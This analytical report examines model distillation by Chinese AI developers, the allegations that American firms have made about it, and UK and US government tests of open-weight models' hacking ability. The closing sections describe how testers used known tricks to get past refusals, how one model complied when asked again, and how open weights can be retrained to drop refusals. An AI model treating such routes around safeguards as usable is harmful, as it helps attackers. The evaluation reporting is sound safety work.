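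The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model without this training also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student with the most training. That student's answers sounded confident whether or not they were right. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from better pretrained models than from more imitation. But a student trained on about 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT scored 27 on the factual test, so imitation could already transfer a narrow skill in 2023.

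Reasoning models gave students something more useful to copy, because a chain of thought shows how the teacher reached its answer. Students still pick up a lot of style from it. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of training most changed the use of words like "wait" and "but". Those words often introduce a check or a correction, so copying the style may help the student reason.

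DeepSeek produced the best-known distillation results in January 2025. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models on 800,000 examples generated with R1 and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, according to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

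| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 (the teacher), 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The largest student scored within about nine points of R1 on all three tests with about a twentieth of the parameters, although R1 uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

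DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion-parameter model could reach the same scores without distillation. It trained the pretrained version with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, using none of R1's text. The resulting model scored lower than the distilled one on the AIME (47.0% against 72.6%), the science questions (55.0% against 62.1%) and the programming problems (40.2% against 57.2%). DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better for small models, and that direct reinforcement learning might never match it for them, even with enormous computing power.

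The comparison excludes the cost of making R1. This is a serious omission for DeepSeek, which paid that cost. Distillation is attractive to other companies because they can download R1 or pay for its answers without paying to develop it.

Reasoning traces are probably not the only reason results improved so much after 2023. DeepSeek also used much better pretrained models for its students, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended, and tested them mainly on the kinds of problems they had trained on.

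R1 is also unusually easy to distill from because it shows its full chain of thought. The leading American companies hide their models' chains of thought or show only a summary, which makes distillation harder but does not prevent it. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models still gained some ability from the summaries that commercial frontier models provide.

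### Narrow gains and missing knowledge

The smallest student in DeepSeek's table solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse than GPT-4o on science and programming. Someone who saw only the mathematics score would badly overestimate the student's overall ability.

Epoch AI found the same unevenness when it estimated how much pretraining computation distillation had saved the Qwen students. It estimated a several-fold saving on the science questions and a more than hundredfold saving on an easier set of mathematics problems. It guessed, with low confidence, that the saving for broad ability was several-fold. It also noted that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it believes are distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts, and it doubted that a student could be a hundred times smaller than its teacher and keep the same range of abilities.

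Facts and skills seem to transfer differently. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) built artificial tasks in which they could give the teacher extra facts, extra skill at combining facts, or both. In four models from three families, on-policy distillation passed on the skill but very few of the facts.

The coffee example suggests why. The student gets feedback only on words it writes. If it gives "mug" almost no probability, it almost never writes "mug" and so is almost never rewarded for it. Forward KL avoids this problem because it weights each word by the teacher's probability instead of the student's, and Tang and Yang found that switching to it restored the transfer of facts. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text weights words the same way, so a follower that wants both facts and skills has a reason to use both methods.

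*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) suggests that on-policy distillation mostly makes a student more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Distillation raised every student's accuracy on a single attempt, but in most cases it barely changed the share of problems the student could solve at least once in many attempts. No student's single-attempt accuracy after distillation reached the share of problems it could solve in many attempts before distillation.

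Other results are a little more favourable. In Alibaba's experiment, the share of AIME problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with on-policy distillation but did not rise with reinforcement learning. That is about one extra problem on a 30-problem exam, so it hardly contradicts the general finding. Greater reliability is still valuable, because a coding agent that succeeds nine times in ten is far more useful than one that succeeds once in ten, even if both can do the task.

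### When a stronger teacher produces a worse student

Small student models often can't make use of a strong teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems, using either long or short chains of thought. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 27.0 across five tests after training on the long chains and 34.2 after training on the short ones. A 32-billion-parameter model did better with the long chains, averaging 73.0 against 59.3. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.9 when trained on a mix of one long solution to every four short ones, which was higher than with either kind alone.

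Size isn't the only obstacle. Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model three teachers and tested it on 172 hard programming problems, each scored out of 100. One teacher was a copy of the student already improved through reinforcement learning, and the other two were stronger Qwen models.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student's score after training |
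|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | – | 7.1 |
| The student's own improved copy | 14.7 | 13.0–14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 35.0 | 3.1–3.4 |

The two strongest teachers roughly halved the student's score. Under their feedback, the student's reasoning shrank from a typical 57,000 tokens per problem to a few thousand. The improved copy worked better because it gave the student's own tokens a higher probability. Ma used that measure to correctly predict which of two teachers would do better in mathematics. Two comparisons can't establish a general rule, especially when the winner in each was a later version of the student.

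Training on a stronger model's text can also fail. When Ma fine-tuned the same student on solutions written by Kimi K3, the student's score fell to 0.3. This was a single brief run on a small model, so it is weak evidence about K3 as a teacher, but a follower can't count on improving just by training on the best model's answers.

Distillation can also damage skills that the student already has. Li, Zuo and colleagues distilled a 7-billion-parameter model into a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and scored slightly lower than its teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Using the student's own weaker, earlier version as the teacher had almost exactly the same effect. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that the most capable teacher was not always the best one, and argued that a teacher's value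 depends on whether its feedback separates the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones.

Developers can reduce the mismatch by fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers before the teacher starts grading. Li, Zuo and colleagues fixed some failing runs this way, and Alibaba trains its smaller image-and-text models in the same order, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). When Ma tried this method with Qwen3.8-Flash, the student no longer collapsed, but on average it ended up only slightly above its original score.

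Nearly all of these experiments used students with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas V4 Pro has more than a trillion. Large students probably have less trouble learning from a strong teacher, since the bigger models in the 2025 study learned more from long chains of thought and from larger teachers. It is less clear that size helps when the teacher reasons in an unfamiliar way. Interconnects reports that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, and describes choosing and mixing the data as a research problem in itself.

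### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

People sometimes argue that a follower that relies on distillation can never overtake the leader, because a copy cannot be better than the original. The mathematics partly supports this. Apart from the term for the correct word, the losses above are lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so copying stops changing the student once it matches the teacher. Gudibande and colleagues described imitators as roughly limited by the model they imitate.

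Filtering weakens this argument. Suppose a teacher solves each problem in a set 40% of the time. If the developer collects eight attempts at each problem and keeps only the correct ones, about 98% of the problems will have at least one correct solution (1 − 0.6⁸). The student then trains only on correct solutions, so it could become more reliable than the teacher on such problems without learning anything the teacher could not do.

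Some students have also reportedly done better than their teachers. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) cites earlier work in which a student matched or beat a teacher of the same size. Interconnects reports that a Claude Sonnet model, probably 3.5, overtook the larger Opus, and credits much of this to distillation from Opus inside Anthropic. That is an outsider's inference, and Anthropic may have improved Sonnet in other ways at the same time. In Ma's experiment, the students roughly tied with their teacher, the improved copy. They scored slightly higher than it did when only the best of five attempts counted (21.9 to 22.7, against 21.7) but slightly lower on average.

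A student can surpass its teacher, but it is unlikely to get far ahead by copying alone. Reinforcement learning can take it further because it rewards correct answers, whether or not the teacher would have written them. But the student has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and Interconnects points out that another model's text cannot replace them. Epoch AI expects companies with little computing power to need their own training problems and reinforcement learning, however much they distill. DeepSeek had more reason than most to promote distillation, but wrote that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger pretrained models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

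## How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation

Distillation has probably shortened the Chinese followers' lag by some months, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is the main reason they are so close. American companies have published counts of how often Chinese developers used their models, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

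### What American companies and officials allege

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 23 February 2026) makes the most detailed allegations. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. It attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

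MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools, according to Anthropic. DeepSeek was more interested in reasoning. It also had Claude grade answers, and write inoffensive replies to questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

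OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. In June, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) described a letter to two senators in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That was more than the total for the three earlier companies combined.

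The broadest allegation came in September from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named the same four developers plus Z.ai and StepFun. It said that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the "core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy.

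Some of the agencies' details can't be right as written. They list GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before Grok 4 came out in July and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then their dates are slightly off. The mistake is a reason not to rely on their account of how DeepSeek made R1, though it doesn't refute the general allegation.

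Reuters instead reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. Its findings, published in November in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), are easier to check because the Chinese researchers described their own methods. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. The documents show that distillation from American models is common in China and done openly. But the projects Reuters described are small, and they are weak evidence of how much distillation contributed to the strongest Chinese models.

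The providers counted the exchanges themselves, and SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger action against the practice, warned in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody had independently verified the counts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the disclosure to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. It attributed the traffic to those companies with "high confidence", but relied largely on records that outsiders can't see.

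The counts could be too low or too high. They leave out any exchanges Anthropic failed to notice and all use of other companies' models. But the security agencies said that MiniMax also used Claude for its own software development, so some of the exchanges may have been ordinary programming work rather than collection of training data.

### How the Chinese side has replied

The Chinese embassy in Washington called a White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment in June. The fullest replies came in July, after the launch of Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. He presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs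 had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. He said that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Fable 5 first came out on 9 June, but the US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June and Anthropic switched it off worldwide in response, so 1 July is presumably when it came back.

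Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Fable 5 was used in K3's pretraining, but they don't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on its outputs. DeepSeek's main training runs for R1-Zero and R1 together took less than 12 days. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, a rate that would yield about 9 million in two weeks. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for months beforehand. So K3 may well have been trained on some of Fable 5's outputs, but they could have affected only the last stages of its training.

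On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases and to Chinese strength in front-end coding. The coding argument is weak, since a student model can surpass its teacher in one skill. The charge of a double standard is harder to assess. Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but this is hearsay.

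Chinese officials were less categorical in private. Reuters reported that in talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

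### Turning exchanges into training data

The amount of text in the 16 million exchanges matters more than their number. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, guessed that an exchange might contain 10,000–25,000 tokens. He compared this with Olmo 3, an open American model he had worked on, whose developers fine-tuned it on 20 billion tokens. He thought a set ten times as large would be very reasonable. The table applies his guess to all four companies.

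| Company | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each | Multiple of Olmo 3's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 720 billion | 14–36 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion | 6.5–16 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion | 1.7–4.3 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion | 0.08–0.19 |

MiniMax and Moonshot together could have gathered about 160–410 billion tokens, or 8 to 20 times Olmo 3's set. Lambert considered that enough to make a meaningful difference to a model's post-training. But it is far too little to replace pretraining, since even 410 billion tokens is about 1% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V4 Pro.

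These are probably overestimates of the usable data. In coding work, much of an exchange may be the customer's own files, from which a student model learns little about the teacher. Developers also throw away bad answers. On the other hand, Lambert pointed out that the exchanges were a small part of all the synthetic data that people generate with American companies' models.

Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, V4, and guessed that a small team had made them without most of the company knowing. He is right about V4's general ability but may be slightly too dismissive about particular skills. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1's reasoning into smaller models, and DeepSeek might have collected nearly that many. But it spread them over several purposes, and the set used to distill R1 had more than five times as many examples.

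The companies with the most Claude exchanges don't appear to be the closest to the frontier, as they should be if distillation from Claude were the main thing separating one follower from another. Moonshot had the shortest lag in July 2026 with about an eighth of Alibaba's count. MiniMax had nearly four times Moonshot's count but was not in the top eight when Interconnects ranked the companies with the strongest models that month. DeepSeek does fit the distillation explanation, as it was further behind than Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Exchange counts for four companies over different periods are very weak evidence, especially as the companies may have distilled more from other models than from Claude.

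### Main reason or useful extra

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic made the milder claim that the followers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

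Lambert is closer to the second view. In February he did not think distillation was crucial even to the Chinese companies' post-training. After K3 came out, he wrote that it had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He argues mainly that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, which copying can't replace. He also sees distillation as a way to buy computing power, because a company with money but too few chips can pay for answers from a teacher model that runs on its owner's chips. If he is right about this, distillation is most useful to the companies that export controls are meant to hold back, which gives the official's view some support.

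Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, thinks people overstate how much distillation helps. He says a follower mostly uses a teacher's text to give the student a basic ability to reason before reinforcement learning, which produces the big gains. A company can also do without the teacher, as DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero, but it then needs more computing power. Millidge added that American companies pay human experts to write out their reasoning and train on that, and that Chinese companies could do the same at home but distill because it is cheaper. Zyphra also distills, so he knows the technique well but has some interest in defending it.

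Millidge says the real obstacles in reinforcement learning are finding varied tasks, checking answers accurately and doing good engineering. But a strong teacher model can help with the first two. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader, and that followers sometimes use a leader's model to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. Neither use trains the student on the teacher's text, so a count of training tokens would miss both.

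Much of the disagreement is about how easily followers could replace distillation. Distillation could have supplied a large part of a model's skill even if the developer could have got that skill another way. Kevin Xu, whose newsletter Interconnected is separate from Interconnects, visited most of the leading Chinese developers and concluded that they distill mainly because they are short of good data. China had few companies selling expert-written training data, and the quality was poor. Xu thought this problem could be solved, so losing access to American models would be a temporary setback. He also expected it to hurt independent companies such as Moonshot more than Alibaba, which has data from its other businesses. Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign doesn't disprove this, but it suggests that having other data doesn't always stop a company from distilling.

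The gap between leaders and followers hasn't simply shrunk as distillation increased. It was still widening in February 2026, when Anthropic described the distillation campaigns as growing, and it narrowed between March and July. A delay of months before the data reached finished models could explain both movements, but the leaders' pace also changed. SCSP conceded that benchmark scores alone can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

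Some analysts look for signs of distillation in the models' outputs by checking whether two models overuse the same words and phrases. Epoch AI wrote that one could conclude from this method that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but it was unsure how much weight to give this. A shared style may show that some distillation took place, but it is a poor measure of how much ability was transferred, because student models pick up style easily.

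The newsletter writer thezvi thought that distillation from Claude clearly explained some of K3's progress, but nowhere near all of it. He cited an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the frontier, and his own median guess was that the model as a whole was six months behind. If distillation explained the entire difference, it would have saved Moonshot about two months. This figure is only an indication, because it compares two people's guesses and Moonshot may also have used distilled text in pretraining.

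mtslive, in *America First*, proposed measuring what proportion of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models. It would be a very useful number, but there isn't a good way to get it from outside. Moonshot or Alibaba could estimate it by training the same model with and without a teacher's data.

### A rough check on the computing gap

Another approach is to compare the likely effect of distillation with the followers' shortage of computing power. In April 2026 Epoch AI said that Chinese and open-model companies had roughly a tenth of the leaders' computing power. It estimated, with little confidence, that distillation could make a follower's computing several times as productive, and doubted that this was enough to make up for the gap.

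Besides the distilled Qwen models, Epoch AI cited Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was one of several techniques behind that result, so sixfold is an upper limit on its contribution. Epoch AI's other example was OpenAI's smaller "mini" models. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5 may have several times as many parameters. This is weaker evidence, because votes can split almost evenly between models of quite different ability.

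A follower doesn't need to make up the whole tenfold gap, however, because it reaches each level later, when better methods have made that level cheaper. Let *G* be the leader's advantage in computing power, *a* the factor by which better algorithms cut the computing needed each year, and *L* the follower's lag in months. The part of the gap that the lag doesn't explain is

*R* = *G* / *a*^(*L*/12)

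*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the yearly improvement at about sixfold. With a lag of seven months, the computing needed falls by 6^(7/12), or about 2.8 times. That leaves 10/2.8, or about 3.5 times, for everything else. The next table shows how the answer changes with the lag and the rate of improvement. Fourfold a year is Amodei's estimate, and tenfold illustrates a very fast rate.

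| Lag | Fourfold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 7 months | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 months | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The calculation assumes that the follower learns of better methods as soon as the leader does. If it learns of them three months late, it benefits from only four of the seven months of improvement, and the unexplained part rises from 3.5 to 5.5. The calculation also assumes that the improvement is the same at small and large scale. The estimate of sixfold a year probably includes better training data, some of it distilled, so the 2.8 may already include a little of distillation's effect.

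The starting figure of ten may be too high because it compares the two sides on the same date. A follower seven months behind only has to match what the leader used seven months ago. If the leader's computing power doubles every year, it had a third less then, so the gap to close is 6.7-fold and the unexplained part falls to about 2.3-fold. Chips obtained abroad would shrink it further, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of getting restricted Nvidia chips that way. If the true gap were 20-fold instead, the unexplained part would be about 7-fold.

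Epoch AI estimates that distillation could explain the whole 3.5-fold gap, but so could several other things. Followers save money by not repeating some of the leaders' failed experiments. Lambert noted that they also had fewer customers to serve, so they could use more of their computing power for training. Public tests also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. If the true lag were ten months, only a 2.2-fold gap would be left to explain.

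Moonshot's own inventions are a less obvious explanation. The company said that K3's new architecture, together with better training and data, made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. But K2 came out a year earlier, and the calculation already accounts for general progress faster than 2.5-fold a year. Moonshot's figure and the general pace may not measure the same thing, so Moonshot hasn't necessarily fallen behind, but the 2.5 can't simply be counted toward the remaining 3.5.

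The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much time distillation saves. If it makes computing three times as productive, losing it would set a follower back about seven months at sixfold a year, or five if the follower's computing power also doubled every year. A seven-month lag would grow to 12 to 14 months. If the gain is only 1.5-fold, the setback would be less than three months. Epoch AI's evidence comes mostly from students much smaller than K3 or V4 Pro, and several researchers who build models think the gain is modest, so the lower figure seems more likely for the largest models. In either case, the follower would lose the time only once. Its progress afterwards would depend on its own research, its chips and what it could learn from papers.

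### What happened when leaders restricted access

In April 2026 Kratsios predicted that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If followers depend heavily on distillation, they should slow down when leaders withhold something valuable. Leaders have done this by hiding their models' reasoning and by limiting who could use their best model.

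OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought from the start. Google at first showed Gemini's and later hid them, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation. DeepSeek still released R1 four months after o1, but OpenAI accused it of obtaining the hidden reasoning anyway, so R1 isn't a clear case of a follower building a reasoning model without access to o1's chains of thought.

The gap widened in the 14 months after R1, as one would expect if followers were held back by not seeing the leaders' reasoning. But the rising cost of reinforcement learning could also explain that. R1 also shows its reasoning, so from January 2025 any developer could train on a good model's reasoning. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot still tried to get Claude's. This suggests they thought it was worth having, though as thezvi pointed out, Moonshot would distill even if it helped only a little.

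Subjects that leaders' models refuse to help with are a better test, and hacking is the clearest example. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that K3 is relatively weak at hacking because Anthropic blocks the answers it would have needed to copy. However, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If followers relied on copying, one would not expect the gap to narrow where there was less to copy. But the safeguards don't block ordinary programming, and programming skill carries over to hacking.

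The best test should have been Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners from 7 April 2026. The followers did not visibly slow down. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot released K3 in July, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max three days after K3 (*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*). The gap between Chinese and American models on the ECI shrank over the same months. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable 5 until early 2027, but K3 scored five points below Fable 5, so it did not beat that forecast.

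The restriction was too short to show much about how far followers depend on distillation. A model that came out in June or July could have used data its developer collected before April. Alibaba's alleged campaign began two weeks after the restriction, which suggests that the public versions of Claude were still worth copying. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, which *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5* describes as the same model as Mythos with stronger safeguards. Followers could then learn from most of what it could do, except during the weeks when it was offline.

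Followers could also distill from another model of about the same strength. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scored slightly higher on the ECI than scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's restricted model was ahead of every public model for only 16 days. Testing how much followers depend on distillation would require a leader to keep a clearly better model from them for at least as long as it takes to collect data and train a new generation, without another leader releasing an equally good model in that time.

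## Capabilities that arrive later without safeguards

A follower can matter for safety without taking the lead. Suppose a leader's model becomes good enough at hacking to help criminals, and the leader protects it with filters and access limits. If another developer reaches the same level a few months later and releases its model without such protections, criminals can use that one. The follower's lag therefore limits how long the leader's safeguards can keep a dangerous ability out of reach.

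Hacking is the best field for studying capabilities that arrive later without safeguards, because British and American government testers have measured both how well models hack and how readily they comply with requests to hack.

### The lag in hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, and the most capable ones have always been closed. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

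The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little experience in security, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The token limit doesn't seem to explain these results, because AISI found the same matches when it allowed 50 million tokens on a larger set of 96 tasks.

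The second test used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

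AISI bases its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on these results. The estimate is fair for GLM-5.2 but too short for V4 Pro on long attacks. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, partly because there are fewer ranges. A model may also stall because it can't keep a long plan going, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

AISI's earlier figure of six to ten months came from internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from only a few models, but CAISI's own tests support the new figure, since they also found GLM-5.2 to be as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

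The followers were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. These were probably the easier tasks, but the price matters to an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets and needs only a few to be badly defended.

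### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published their assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. One test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed from 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Given information about each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and its score is the percentage of possible milestones it reaches.

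K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. UK AISI / CAISI found that K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it for 20 on average.

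K3 did better on The Last Ones. The table combines the joint results with earlier ones from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

| Model | Weights | Released | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Feb 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | Apr 2026, to partners only | 22 | 3 |
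| GLM-5.2 | Open | Jun 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | Jul 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models in the joint assessment | Closed | – | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

By average steps, K3 falls between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That puts it about five months behind, about the same as its lag in general ability. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network, in April, and K3, an open-weight model, did so little more than three months later. K3's single complete attack is harder to interpret, though, because one success in ten attempts could be luck and isn't statistically distinguishable from three.

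The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive tools, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route that its designers deliberately included. The result is therefore weak evidence of how K3 would perform against a well-defended bank.

Moonshot has since released K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and the security company Irregular tested its own copy. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers multi-stage simulated attacks and open-ended research on real software. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the simulated attacks. No publicly evaluated model had solved any by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early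 2026, which also suggests that K3 was some months behind them. K3 made progress on the real software tasks but did not complete any.

### How the models responded to requests

None of the three followers' safeguards impeded the testers much. V4 Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, but usually complied when AISI tried again. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either the browser attacks or the network attack.

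GLM-5.2 was more selective. It refused most of the 30 requests in which CAISI clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which don't mention any malicious purpose. Criminals have no reason to state their purpose. Refusing all such work would also hinder security professionals, who build attacks to test their own employers' systems.

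In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did but less often than other Chinese models.

For the joint assessment, the testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. Customers get the models with those safeguards on, so the capability scores don't show what a member of the public could get from each model. An attacker choosing between K3 and an American model would compare K3's 32% with what they could get from the American model despite its safeguards, which may be well below 76%, so K3 could be more useful for crime even though it is much less capable at hacking.

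### Open weights and caution

A developer can't recall published weights, so it can't fix a flaw in an open-weight model's safeguards as it could with a closed model. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that the developer can still stop offering downloads, which may slow the model's spread, and replace the model with a safer version. But anyone who already has a copy can keep it and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2, which come from prompting alone, as a lower bound on what a determined person could get the model to do.

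Open weights also have benefits, and AISI lists several. An organisation can run the model without sending data to the developer, which may be the deciding factor for a hospital with confidential records. It can also adapt the model to a particular job, pay only for the computing, and rely on the model staying the same, because nobody outside can change or discontinue it. Open weights also support collaboration and innovation, and researchers need them for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

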